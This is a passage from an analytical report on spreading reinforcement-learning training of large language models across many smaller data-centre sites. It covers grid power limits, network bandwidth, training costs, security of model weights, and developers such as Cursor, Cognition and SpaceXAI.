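| 80% | 400 MW | 1,600 MW | 5 GW |
| 90% | 200 MW | 1,800 MW | 10 GW |

With the two-thirds share that Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks AI calls conventional, the learner for a 2 GW run would need about 670 MW. Abilene and the two larger sites could each supply that today. At 80%, a 4 GW run like those EPRI expects in 2030 would need an 800 MW learner site, which existing campuses could also supply. The learner for a 2 GW run shrinks to 200 MW, the size at which Epoch AI's 55-month queue begins, only when the share reaches 90%.

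Generating chips may draw less power than learner chips, though, because they often wait for memory. If each learner chip drew 25% more power than a generating chip, the learner would draw 476 MW in a 2 GW run with 80% of its chips generating.

Rollout sites can be far smaller than 200 MW. A 2024 Epoch AI forecast allows 1,700 watts for each H100 chip, including its share of cooling and other equipment. At that rate, 320 chips, the smallest unit on which DeepSeek runs DeepSeek-V3, would draw about half a megawatt. But a developer would choose larger sites, because each site needs staff, permits and a network connection.

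The calculation covers only the RL stage. Pretraining the model on the 400 MW learner site would take five times as long as it would with all 2 GW. To pretrain quickly, a company still needs either a very large site or a way to link several.

### Epoch AI's 10 GW design

Epoch AI's stress test, the synchronous pretraining run over 23 sites, covers that harder case. It places each site near a gas power station with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity. The station with the most spare capacity, Rock Springs in Maryland, generates only about 2% of what it could in a year. Together the sites would draw 10 GW, enough for about 3.7 million Nvidia chips. In about 100 days, the sites would pretrain a model with 72 trillion weights, more than 100 times as many as DeepSeek-V3.

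At 6 petabits a second, each exchange of gradients around the fibre ring takes about 220 milliseconds, compared with nearly 5 seconds of computing. Even if the chips were idle during every exchange, the run would take less than 5% longer.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| 4,800 km of fibre, including installation | $290 million |
| Network switches at 23 sites | $120 million |
| Data-centre buildings | $90 billion |
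| Server racks | $150 billion |

The network costs $410 million, about 0.17% of the $240 billion for buildings and servers.

The weakest assumption is the extrapolated batch of 1.1 billion tokens. If batches larger than DeepSeek's 63 million tokens were useless, each site would have only about 0.28 seconds of work between exchanges. The exchange would take almost as long as the computing, and the run could last up to 80% longer. More bandwidth would help, but it can't remove the 24 milliseconds a signal needs to travel the ring. Epoch AI also doubts that these particular power stations would be ready to provide so much capacity, and expects permits for laying fibre across state lines to be complicated.

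RL removes the need for this network because rollout sites don't exchange gradients, though their traffic is not trivial at very large scale. 1.6 GW would run about 940,000 H100 chips at 1,700 watts each. If each chip generated 1,000 tokens a second, the tokens and their probabilities would total about 60 Gbps across all sites. Adding router replay's record of expert choices would raise that to about 7,300 Gbps for a model shaped like Kimi K2. That is a seventh of what one fibre pair carries in Epoch AI's design, which has about 120 pairs on every link. A developer could probably lease that capacity on existing cables instead of laying new ones.

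Dispersed RL is one of several ways past the limit. If the stress test is right, a company could also spread its pretraining across sites at little extra cost. Other companies avoid the grid queue by generating their own electricity. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* says that at least three of the seven American Stargate sites will use on-site gas plants. In 2025 Epoch AI knew of no planned AI data centre with more than 1 GW of off-grid generation. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers* (2026) finds that the largest proposals from the first half of 2026 would run entirely off the grid, though these are still only proposals. Dispersed RL needs less construction than these other routes, and it can begin with chips already installed in data centres.

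### Sites that can stop for a few hours

Grids have to meet demand at its yearly peak, so they have spare capacity for most of the year. A customer that agrees to cut its use at the peaks can draw on that capacity without new power stations. Norris and colleagues used hourly records from 2016 to 2024 to estimate how much new demand of this kind 22 American grid regions could take without total demand ever exceeding the highest summer or winter peak already seen.

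The grids could serve 76 GW of new demand if the new customers gave up 0.25% of their yearly electricity. That is equivalent to about 22 hours of complete shutdown, the figure Epoch AI quotes, but the cuts would be spread over about 85 hours a year, in episodes averaging 1.7 hours. In 88% of those hours, the new customers could keep at least half their load running.

A rollout site suits these terms well. Its replicas work independently, so an operator asked to cut power use by 30% can switch off 30% of them and leave the rest generating. The learner is harder to scale down because its chips depend on one another at every update.

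Suppose a 2 GW run has a 400 MW learner site and eight rollout sites of 200 MW each. If one rollout site shuts down for 1.7 hours, generation falls by an eighth during that time, and the run loses the equivalent of about 13 minutes' work. If the learner site shuts down instead, training halts for the full 1.7 hours. The developer therefore needs guaranteed power for the learner's 400 MW and can accept interruptions for the other 1,600 MW.

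A stopped site also loses its rollouts in progress. Cursor's system could save them, but it updates the model every 5 to 15 minutes, so a rollout frozen for 1.7 hours would fall another 7 to 20 updates behind by the time it resumed. With an hour's warning, the site could instead finish its current rollouts and start no new ones. That works for rollouts of 5 to 10 minutes but not for tasks that take many hours.

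The sites should also be in different regions, so that they don't all stop together. Norris and colleagues estimated that 92% of the cuts on California's grid would fall in winter, while 92% of those on Arizona Public Service's would fall in summer. The spare capacity is also spread across regions, with the most in PJM (13.3 GW), followed by the Midwestern operator MISO (11.6 GW).

Idle chips are expensive, but pausing for the 22 hours would lose a quarter of a percent of a site's yearly output. Opening one month late would lose more than 30 times as much. Other data centres could accept the same terms by switching to batteries or generators at the peaks, but rollout sites can pause instead and don't need the extra equipment.

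The 76 GW is a rough upper guide to what developers could use. Norris and colleagues left out the limits of transmission lines, so a region could have enough power stations and still be unable to deliver the electricity to a particular town. Data centres that have opened since 2024 will also have used some of that capacity. On the other hand, the estimate excludes the reserve plants that grids keep beyond their highest past peak, and counting them would raise it.

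Flexible sites gain only if grid operators connect them sooner, and American rules on this are unsettled. Energy Secretary Chris Wright proposed moving them to the front of the queue, with studies lasting as little as 60 days. Latitude Media reports that FERC's June orders told operators to accommodate large customers through reduced power use at peak times or locations next to power plants, but did not require a fast-track process. According to the law firm White & Case, operators must also offer interim service, without a guarantee of constant supply, during grid upgrades.

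In October FERC rejected most of PJM's plan for cutting off large customers that bring no matching new generation. The commission said the plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*, 2026). PJM then proposed to study requests from customers and power plants together in a one-year review (Howland, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, 2026). If the review took only a year, developers would have much less reason to split a run across sites to escape the queue.

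### Power, chips and local consent

A 2 GW run spread over nine sites still needs 2 GW in total. EPRI expects AI data centres in the United States to grow from 5 GW of capacity in 2025 to more than 50 GW by 2030, and dispersal changes only where that load falls. In principle, the increase would fit within the 76 GW, but factories, electric cars and ordinary data centres will need some of the same capacity.

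Dispersal doesn't increase the supply of chips. Epoch AI forecast in 2024 that power would probably be the first limit to bind, followed by chip manufacturing, where the bottlenecks were advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory attached to AI chips. Generation depends heavily on that memory, so a company that solves its power problem with rollout sites may reach the memory limit sooner.

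The people who live near a proposed site also have to accept it. On 3 November 2026, American voters decided nearly 40 local ballot measures on data centres in ten states. Mahoney's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, and that 77% of voters rejected data-centre development. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites a CNBC count of 41 measures. Voters' complaints included utility bills, water use and air pollution. Betz's *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (2026) adds land use and local control.

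Citizens, rather than elected officials, had started more than half of the measures, so the votes probably came from towns where opposition was unusually strong. But opposition also extends beyond elections. Data Center Watch, a monitoring project, counted at least 75 projects worth $130 billion that public opposition delayed or blocked in the first three months of the year (Fortune, 2026).

Dispersal could make consent harder to get, because more towns have to approve. Suppose each town has a 70% chance of approving a project, independently of the others. A developer that needs one campus and applies in three towns has a 97% chance of at least one approval. A developer that needs eight rollout sites would have to apply in 16 towns to have the same chance of at least eight approvals. Smaller sites should meet less resistance, since they use less water and power, but a town that has banned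 all data centres will refuse a small one too.

Developers can avoid some of these votes by putting rollout sites abroad, as Cognition did, or by using existing data centres, as Cursor did when few customers needed its chips.

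## Whether a gigawatt campus keeps its advantage

If a developer can put most of a training run in ordinary data centres, a gigawatt campus may not be worth what it costs. Fireworks AI, which ran Composer 2's generating chips, makes a version of this argument. It complains that people treat frontier training as a "king's game" for the few companies with one enormous cluster, and thinks they are wrong about RL. The full argument against giant campuses has four premises:

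1. RL takes a large share of a developer's computing.
2. Developers can generate rollouts almost anywhere.
3. Enough chips are available at scattered sites, and they cost no more than chips on a big campus.
4. The learner that remains is small.

Fireworks AI itself claims less than this and accepts that a giant cluster can be the right tool for synchronous pretraining. Its commercial interests are mixed, because it sells remote rollouts but also has a multi-year partnership with Microsoft, which is building one of the largest campuses.

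### How much of the work can leave the campus

Epoch AI expects that much of the computing in a 10 GW run would go to rollouts and synthetic data (training text written by a model), rather than to pretraining. That supports the premise that RL takes a large share, but only the generation part of RL can easily move. If pretraining and the learner stay on the campus, then

share of computing that stays = 1 − (RL share × generation share)

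| RL's share of training compute | Stays if 80% of RL is generation | Stays if 90% of RL is generation |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 84% | 82% |
| 50% | 60% | 55% |
| 80% | 36% | 28% |
| 100% | 20% | 10% |

The last row describes a company that starts from someone else's finished model, as Cognition did with SWE-2. A company that pretrains its own models belongs in one of the rows above and could still need a very large site.

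A campus also lets its owner move chips from one stage of training to the next. Suppose a developer has 2 GW of chips, and each model needs 100 gigawatt-days of pretraining and 100 gigawatt-days of RL, with generation making up 80% of the RL. On a single campus, each stage can use all the chips and takes 50 days, so a model takes 100 days.

Now suppose the campus has 1.2 GW and scattered rollout sites have the other 0.8 GW. The rollout sites can't be used for pretraining, so the developer keeps them in use by overlapping two models. For 100 days, 1 GW of the campus pretrains the next model while the other 0.2 GW acts as the learner for the current one. The developer still finishes a model every 100 days, but each one now takes 200 days from start to finish. That is a serious delay in a market where SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI division, released Grok 4.6 five weeks after Grok 4.5.

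Serving users takes the same equipment as generating rollouts, so a company with many customers can switch the chips at its rollout sites between the two jobs, as Cursor did. This makes scattered sites more attractive to companies with a popular product.

The learner uses a small share of a run's power, but it can still need a very large site. If generation takes 80% of the power, a 10 GW run needs a 2 GW learner site, about twice the size of today's largest campuses.

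### Price and availability of scattered chips

Cursor and Cognition both found small blocks of chips easier to rent than one big cluster. There is a lot of capacity outside the best-known campuses, since the 86 large sites that Epoch AI tracks hold an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. But much of the rest must already be in use or not for rent.

Prices are harder to judge. The cheapest scattered chips are those a company already owns but isn't using, such as serving chips that sit idle at night. The gaming cards that produced ECHO-2's savings have too little memory to be practical for a trillion-weight model, so a developer has to rent data-centre servers much like those on a campus.

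Large sites may also be cheaper to build. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* reports that a draft of the company's prospectus listed a cost of $2.7 million per megawatt for the first two clusters at Colossus 2, its Tennessee campus. That is about a quarter of the industry benchmark. The figure can't include the chips, because racks cost about $15 million per megawatt in Epoch AI's 10 GW design. Adding racks at that price would bring Colossus 2 to $17.7 million per megawatt and a typical site to about $25.8 million, so SpaceX would save nearly a third.

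SpaceX removed the figure from the final filing, and the low cost may come more from how SpaceX builds than from the size of the site. If so, a company could build cheaply at 200 MW too. Still, the figure is evidence against the premise that scattered capacity costs no more than capacity at one site.

A campus bought today also loses its lead quickly. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so a record-holding site that doesn't expand has only about 30% of the new record a year later. The record for electrical power doubles more slowly, every ten months, which implies that computing per watt at the largest sites doubles about every 23 months. A developer who uses older chips at scattered sites would need more electricity for the same work.

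### What Cursor did after Composer 2

Cursor has tried both approaches. It trained Composer 2, a good model, on scattered clusters. In April 2026, the month after releasing it, Cursor announced a partnership with SpaceX, saying it wanted to push its training much further but had been "bottlenecked by compute". The scattered clusters apparently weren't enough for that further training.

Cursor wrote in *Introducing Composer 2.5* that the model started from Kimi K2.5, like its predecessor. The company was also training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times the total compute, on Colossus 2, which it described as having a million H100-equivalents.

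In June, Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said the model had 1.5 trillion weights and that training had used more than 100,000 GPUs, according to 凤凰网's *刚被马斯克收购，Cursor甩出1.5万亿参数“核弹* (2026), a Chinese news report. Cursor had not disclosed whether those chips were reserved for its run, according to RuntimeWire's *Cursor Says 1.5T Parameter Coding Model Is Training on 100k GPUs*.

The model came out on 8 July as Grok 4.5. Cursor's *Grok 4.5 is now available!* calls it the company's first model trained with SpaceXAI. The two companies pretrained a new mixture-of-experts model, continued training it on trillions of tokens of Cursor's data, and then used RL on problems that the best existing models could not solve. Reuters' *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5 model for coding, agentic tasks* (2026) puts the hardware at tens of thousands of Nvidia GB300 chips, below Truell's figure.

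Quartz (2026), citing Axios, reported that Grok 4.5 did not beat the largest recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) says that SpaceXAI made Grok 4.6 by training Grok 4.5 for longer, then adding fine-tuning on example answers and more RL. Grok 4.6 came closer to the best models, scoring 61 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine benchmarks. That was level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and one point behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

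Cursor's move is good evidence that pretraining a large model takes a large site, which Fireworks AI already accepts, but it is much weaker evidence about RL. Cursor had avoided most pretraining by starting from a free Chinese model, and it stopped doing so when it wanted a base model of its own. Neither company has said where the rollouts for Grok 4.5 ran.

The move doesn't show that Cursor needed a gigawatt either. A GB300 has about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100, so 100,000 of them would be 250,000 H100-equivalents, a quarter of Colossus 2's total. Epoch AI estimates the whole campus at 946 MW, which puts the run at around 240 MW.

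Cursor's praise for the campus has come from a company that SpaceX, the campus's owner, already owned or would later buy. Cursor (2026) welcomed access to "the largest fleet of GPUs in the world", and SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August. Ehsan (2026), in *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build*, puts the price at $42.5 billion and reports that SpaceX renamed Cursor's product on 30 November. In *Introducing Grok 4.5*, Cursor also promised more models of Composer's size, which could still be trained across scattered clusters.

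Having the site with the most computing power hasn't put SpaceXAI ahead. Epoch AI ranks its Colossus 2 first by computing power, although Amazon's New Carlisle site has more electrical capacity. SpaceXAI had planned to release Grok 5 in the first quarter of 2026, but it was still not out in early December, according to 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026). In November, Musk conceded that Grok 4.8 was not as good as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. He also said engineers had spent six to eight months rewriting the training software, so SpaceXAI may have been short of working software rather than chips.

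### One site with many uses

A campus owner can change what the chips do. In April, Musk said Colossus 2 was training seven models at once, including one with 6 trillion weights and one with 10 trillion. The campus also supplies computing power to Anthropic, one of SpaceXAI's main competitors.

That arrangement began at Colossus 1, an older site in Memphis. IDC's *Anthropic, SpaceXAI, and the New Compute Race in AI* (2026) puts it at more than 300 MW and about 220,000 GPUs, used for both training and serving users. Verdict reports that Anthropic later extended the deal to Colossus 2. Anthropic will pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026), though either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice.

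凤凰网 reports that the agreements cover about 325,000 GPUs. If the monthly payment covers all of them, Anthropic pays about $5.30 per GPU-hour. A giant campus is therefore a much safer investment, because an owner whose own models disappoint can rent out the chips.

But the contract doesn't show whether concentrating chips is valuable. Anthropic may be paying for 325,000 chips without caring that they are in two places. If it uses most of them to serve users, ten smaller sites would have worked as well. Comparing the contract price with the price of the same chips in small blocks would show how much extra a customer pays to have them together.

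Epoch AI argues that central sites are simpler to run and suit any future training method. Whatever works across distant sites also works on one campus, but a method that needs heavy communication might work only on the campus.

New training methods can favour a single campus if they need more data per token, as one used for Composer 2.5 does. When a rollout contains a mistake, such as a call to a tool that doesn't exist, Cursor inserts a short hint at that point and runs the policy again with the hint included. Training then moves the original policy's token probabilities towards those of the hinted version. This requires the probability of every possible next token, not just the chosen one. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and two bytes per probability, that is 200 kilobytes per token, 25,000 times the 8 bytes that a rollout site normally returns.

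Cursor can avoid sending all this by having the learner run the hinted version itself, and only for the turns with mistakes. But that adds work to the learner, which lowers the generation share. If developers came to rely on a separate, larger teacher model for whole rollouts, they would have a much stronger reason to keep the teacher and the learner at one site.

Pretraining has become more demanding too. Cursor uses the Muon optimiser for continued pretraining. Muon works on whole blocks of weights, but each chip holds only slices of them, so at every update the chips exchange slices, assemble complete blocks, do the calculation and send the results back. Cursor overlaps these transfers with the calculations, and the whole operation takes 0.2 seconds for a trillion-weight model, which is as long as a single network round trip between continents could take.

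### More copies of the weights to protect

Every rollout site needs a complete copy of the policy, so using more sites gives a thief more places to steal it from. If each site independently had a 1% chance of a successful theft in a year, the risk would be 1% for a run at one site and 8.6% for a run with a learner site and eight rollout sites. The true odds are unknown, but small rented sites are probably easier to break into than a campus with its own security staff.

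Anyone who stole the base snapshot in Fireworks AI's system could load it with ordinary software, because it is in a standard file format and comes with the settings and the tokeniser (the table that turns text into tokens) needed to run it. A delta alone is nearly useless, but a thief with one full snapshot and access to the deltas could keep an up-to-date copy of the model. Encryption protects the files in storage and on the network, but the chips work on decrypted weights unless they have special hardware protection.

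A thief who stole the rounded weights from a rollout site could run the model and fine-tune it for other purposes. Continuing the same training run would be harder, because only the learner holds the unrounded weights and the optimiser's running averages.

An operator can slow the theft of model weights by limiting how much data leaves each site. For example, a trillion-weight model might be updated every four minutes using the 1.6 GB batch of rollouts described earlier. With eight sites splitting the batch equally, each needs to send only 0.2 GB per update, or 0.8 MB a second. If the operator caps outgoing traffic at twice that rate, a thief using the spare half would need two weeks to copy 1 TB of weights.

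Router replay weakens this defence because its record of expert choices raises each site's traffic to about 100 MB a second. A thief with that much spare capacity could copy the model in under three hours. Compressing the record would therefore improve security as well as save bandwidth.

Companies that serve their models from many data centres already accept much of the risk that someone will steal the weights. The added exposure is greatest for a model still in training, which may be months from release and more capable than anything its developer sells. It also depends on the base model. Cursor's Composer 2 and Cognition's SWE-1.7 started from models that anyone could download, so a thief would have gained only the later training. A laboratory that spent billions on a secret base model would have far more to lose, so the two companies' willingness to use scattered sites is weak evidence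 of what such a laboratory would accept.

### Linking campuses

A company that runs out of power at one site can also join several large sites with private fibre. Unlike a set of rollout sites, linked campuses can pretrain a model together, but they need connections with far more capacity. The links in Epoch AI's 10 GW design have 600,000 times the capacity of the 10 Gbps link that can keep a rollout site supplied with deltas.

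Epoch AI cites Microsoft's plan for a wide-area network that would let training runs use several Azure regions at once, including the Fairwater site in Wisconsin. Google did something similar, but over shorter distances and with less difficulty, when it pretrained Gemini 2.5 across nearby buildings. Both companies can afford several big campuses, and linking them makes each one more valuable, so these examples don't support the idea that scattered small sites will replace campuses.

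Epoch AI, which has no data centres of its own, expects companies to build single campuses first and, above 10 GW, to link sites of a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts each. Some builders are aiming for 10 GW in one place. The developer Crusoe says its 1.8 GW data centre in Wyoming can grow that large.

If the power of the largest campus kept doubling every ten months, it would reach 10 GW in the second half of 2029. Fairwater's planned size is well below that trend, so companies may have to start linking campuses before any one of them reaches 10 GW.

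## Whether dispersal makes strong reasoning models cheaper to train

Dispersed RL lowers the cost of training strong reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem step by step before answering), but it does not make them cheap. A developer has three costs: a large block of chips in one place, the chip-hours the run uses, and a good model to start from. Dispersal removes most of the first cost. Very few companies can pay for a gigawatt campus, let alone several linked ones, and Cursor trained Composer 2 without one. Dispersal lowers the cost of chip-hours only a little, and it does not reduce the cost of the starting model.

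### The block of chips

In Epoch AI's 10 GW design, buildings and servers cost $240 billion for about 3.7 million chips, or $65,000 per chip. At that price, 10,000 chips would cost $650 million, while renting that many for a month would cost $38 million at $5.30 per chip per hour, roughly what Anthropic seems to pay SpaceX. Owning may still be cheaper in the long run, since $65,000 spread over five years is about $1.50 an hour before electricity. But the owner needs the money up front and enough work to keep the chips busy for years.

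A company can also rent a large block of chips, but providers often want a long commitment. *AuroraRL* compares offers for 16 H100 chips. They cost $32 an hour with a one-day minimum, or $38 with a one-week minimum, if a fast network connects them. Eight chips from each of two providers, joined by an ordinary internet link, cost $27 an hour with a one-hour minimum. Someone who needs the chips for 48 hours but has to rent them for a week pays for 3.5 times as many hours as they need. A one-week minimum doesn't matter for a month-long run, but Cognition, which needed far more chips, would have had to book a single cluster many months ahead.

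Dispersal doesn't remove this cost entirely, because the developer still has to find one block of chips for the learner.

### Cheaper chip-hours

*AuroraRL* also estimates how many tokens a dollar buys when the learner and the rollout chips are in different places, compared with a single cluster that has a fast network.

| | 8-billion-weight model | 14-billion-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Dispersed chips | 4 H100s and 8 A100s | 6 H100s and 12 A100s |
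| Price per hour | $15.88 | $23.82 |
| Tokens per second | 15,900 | 14,000 |
| Single cluster | 8 H100s | 16 H100s |
| Price per hour | $19.92 | $39.84 |
| Tokens per second | 16,500 | 14,800 |
| Dispersed tokens per dollar, relative to single cluster | 1.21 times | 1.59 times |

The 1.59 figure overstates dispersal's advantage. The developers count two A100s as one H100, so the dispersed chips for the larger model are equivalent to 12 H100s. The single cluster is charged for 16 because the provider rents fast-network H100s only in groups of eight. But its speed is estimated from the dispersed run's timings, so it reflects the work of 12 H100s, and the other four add to the cost but not the speed. If the cluster were charged for 12 chips, the advantage would fall to about 1.19 times.

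Both results then come from cheaper chips. The scattered chips cost about 20% less per hour and run about 5% slower, so each token is roughly a sixth cheaper. The saving should be smaller for a big model, because its learner needs the expensive network. If the learner uses a fifth of the chips, the saving is about 13%. It may be even smaller for a trillion-weight model, because each rollout replica spans several servers and needs a fast network of its own.

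ECHO-2 saved 33 to 36% on an 8-billion-weight model but only 4.6% on a 32-billion-weight one. The larger saving depends heavily on the price of the data-centre chips. Song and colleagues used Google Cloud's price of $3.06 an hour for an A100, but judging by the prices in *AuroraRL*, A100s were available elsewhere for about $1. At that price, with the same timings and nine gaming cards at $0.35 an hour each, the saving on the smaller model falls to between 3 and 8%.

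A developer could save more by shopping around. In the *AuroraRL* comparison, Google charges $176 an hour for 16 on-demand H100s, more than six times the cheapest offer. Even Google's discounted chips, which it can take back at short notice, cost about $64 an hour.

### What one run costs

Developers rarely publish the full cost of an RL run, but some have published chip counts. The table uses the price *AuroraRL* gives for an H100 in a cluster with a fast network, $2.49 an hour.

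| Basis for the estimate | Chips | Length | Chip-hours | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-3, Prime Intellect's 106-billion-weight model | 512 | Two months | 0.75 million | $1.9 million |
| SWE-1.6, for which Cognition used "thousands" of chips | 4,000 (assumed) | 30 days (assumed) | 2.9 million | $7.2 million |
| MiniMax's RL for a 3-trillion-weight model | 10,000 | 30 days (assumed) | 7.2 million | $18 million |

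Newer chips cost more per hour but do more work. At $5.30 an hour, the last two runs would cost $15 million and $38 million. INTELLECT-3's two months included a stage of learning from example answers, so RL alone cost less than the figure in the table.

Cursor's figures for Composer 2.5 allow a different estimate. According to Cursor's *介绍 Composer 2.5*, 85% of the model's compute went into "additional training and RL". That includes Cursor's continued pretraining, so the share for RL alone is lower, and Cursor has not published it. BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* reports that Cursor's chart splits the other 15% equally between Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Kimi K2.5, the models Composer 2.5 came from. The cost of Cursor's own share then follows in three steps:

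1. Digital Applied (2026) puts Kimi K2's pretraining at 15.5 trillion tokens. DeepSeek used 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens for DeepSeek-V3. Kimi K2 uses 32 billion weights per token and DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion, so Kimi K2 should have needed about 2.4 million chip-hours.
2. If that is 7.5% of Composer 2.5's total, the total is about 32 million chip-hours.
3. Cursor's 85% is then about 27 million chip-hours, which would cost $68 million at $2.49 an hour.

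This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more, since it relies on a second-hand description of a chart and on DeepSeek's efficiency. It is at least plausible for a company with tens of thousands of GPUs, because 27 million chip-hours would occupy about 19,000 H100s for two months. For Composer 2, Digital Applied reports a split of one quarter for the base model and three quarters for Cursor's own training. The same method gives about $36 million for Cursor's part.

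A 13% saving from dispersal would save about $250,000 on a run like INTELLECT-3 and at most $9 million on Composer 2.5. None of the estimates include the cost of failed runs, staff, or the sandboxes in which the model practises. Cognition's repeated restarts suggest a realistic budget would allow for several attempts.

### Where the starting model comes from

By the same estimate, Kimi K2 and K2.5 account for about 5 million chip-hours of Composer 2.5's compute, or $12 million in rent. That figure understates what the two models are worth to Cursor, because Moonshot AI also had to pay for researchers, data and unsuccessful experiments, and it needed one large cluster for the pretraining.

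The model that became Grok 4.5 gives a better idea of what it costs to train without starting from a free model. Cursor put its total compute at ten times as much. If the comparison is with Composer 2.5, that is about 320 million chip-hours, or $800 million, and would take nearly two months on the equivalent of 250,000 H100s. Some of the extra cost was for making the model much larger, as well as for replacing Kimi, but few start-ups could spend even a tenth of it.

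Cognition's scores depended heavily on the starting model. On FrontierCode 1.1 Main, its RL raised Kimi K2.7 Code from 30.1% to 42.3%, but Kimi K3, a newer free model, scored 44.2% before Cognition had trained it. Kimi K3 started 14 points above Kimi K2.7 Code, and Cognition's RL then added about 6 more.

But RL is still useful when the starting model is good. SWE-2.1 scored far higher than SWE-2, though both were trained from the same base model, and Pan and colleagues argue that their gains on Kimi K2.7 are evidence against a low ceiling on this kind of training.

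### How close they come to the best closed models

Cognition published these scores, in per cent, when it released SWE-2.1 in November 2026:

| Test | SWE-2.1 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.2 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 41.3 | 47.3 | 43.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 50.0 | 65.8 | 61.5 |
| ProgramBench | 44.0 | 65.0 | 66.0 |
| SWE-Atlas QA | 71.0 | 77.4 | 61.3 |
| SWE Marathon v1.2 | 54.9 | 73.1 | 68.8 |

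SWE-2.1 is a strong coding model, but it trails Opus 5.5 by 6 points on Cognition's own benchmark and by 16 to 21 points on Terminal-Bench, ProgramBench and SWE Marathon. The table leaves out Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, so the gap with the best closed models may be larger.

SWE-2 looked closer to the best models two months earlier. Cognition reported that it scored within a point of Claude Fable 5.1 on FrontierCode 1.1 Main, at 64% lower cost. But on the harder Terminal-Bench 4 it scored 27.3%, compared with 55.8% for Fable 5.1.

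A company's own tests can also overstate how well its model performs. Cursor reports 79.8% for Composer 2.5 on SWE-Bench Multilingual, almost level with Claude Opus 4.7's 80.5%, but Cognition's comparison gives Composer 2.5 only 71.6%. Different harnesses could account for much of the gap between the two Composer scores, since Cursor trained the model in its own harness. All of this evidence concerns software work, which has plenty of checkable tasks, so it doesn't show that a company could catch up as far in law or biology by the same method.

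### Dependence on a few Chinese laboratories

Composer 2, Composer 2.5, SWE-1.7, SWE-2 and SWE-2.1 all started from models that Moonshot AI released. Other Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Z.ai, publish large models too. American developers publish fewer models that code as well. Meta's 816-billion-weight Muse Spark Open scored 24.5% on FrontierCode 1.1 Main, a little over half the score of Moonshot's Kimi K3.

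Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2 Flash* (2026) describes a model built on Inkling-Small, a 276-billion-weight base model from the American company Thinking Machines. Cognition trained it first on a few trillion tokens of code, scientific articles and other text, and then with RL.

| Test | Inkling-Small | SWE-2 Flash | SWE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 21.5% | 45.5% | 50.0% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 3.2% | 24.0% | 23.8% |
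| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 0.9% | 20.0% | 27.3% |

SWE-2 Flash has a tenth as many weights as SWE-2 but nearly matches it on some coding tests, so a weak base is less of a handicap than it seems. The extra text training was probably affordable. Inkling-Small uses only 12 billion weights per token, so at DeepSeek's efficiency, training it on three trillion tokens would take about 175,000 chip-hours and cost less than half a million dollars. But GLM 5.3 Flash, a Chinese open model of similar size, scored 41.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, twice SWE-2 Flash's score.

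Political decisions in either the US or China could cut off access to the Chinese models. In April 2026 two committees of the US House of Representatives began investigating American companies' use of Chinese AI. The committees wrote to Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, about Composer 2 (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks*, 2026). They were worried about cybersecurity, intellectual property and the models' origins. Moonshot AI had already said, in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks AI under an authorised commercial partnership.

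The committees published their findings on 20 November. Airbnb and DoorDash also use these models, according to Constantin (2026), in *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds*. Cursor told the committees that it plans to explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk, according to Faisal (2026), in *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models*. Cursor can do so because it now has SpaceX's chips and its own base model. Cognition released SWE-2.1, built on Kimi K3, four days after the report came out.

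China could also stop supplying open models. Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens* reported in August that Beijing was considering restricting overseas access to its leading models. Neither government can easily remove the copies of Kimi K3 that people have already downloaded, though Washington could forbid American companies to use them. Without new releases, companies that rely on open models would have to keep improving an ageing base model while the closed laboratories pretrained new ones.

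### Volunteer and pooled networks

People without tens of millions of dollars could in principle pool their machines. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest pretraining runs on such networks had used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest commercial models, such as Grok 4. But the compute used on these networks was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for frontier training. If both trends continued, the networks would catch up in about five and a half years.

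Epoch AI doubts that they will continue for that long. The author, who also calls training at frontier scale over the internet technically feasible, thinks the main difficulty is getting enough people to contribute chips. Two earlier networks give a rough idea of how many might:

- Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ calculations a second. A hundred days at that speed would come to about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, similar to the training of GPT-4 or Llama 3.
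- Bitcoin's network represents about $30 billion of equipment. The same money would build a data centre of roughly a gigawatt, which could train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ calculations, enough for a frontier model when Epoch AI was writing.

Epoch AI concludes that the networks could grow to between 30 and 3,000 times their size at the time but are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade.

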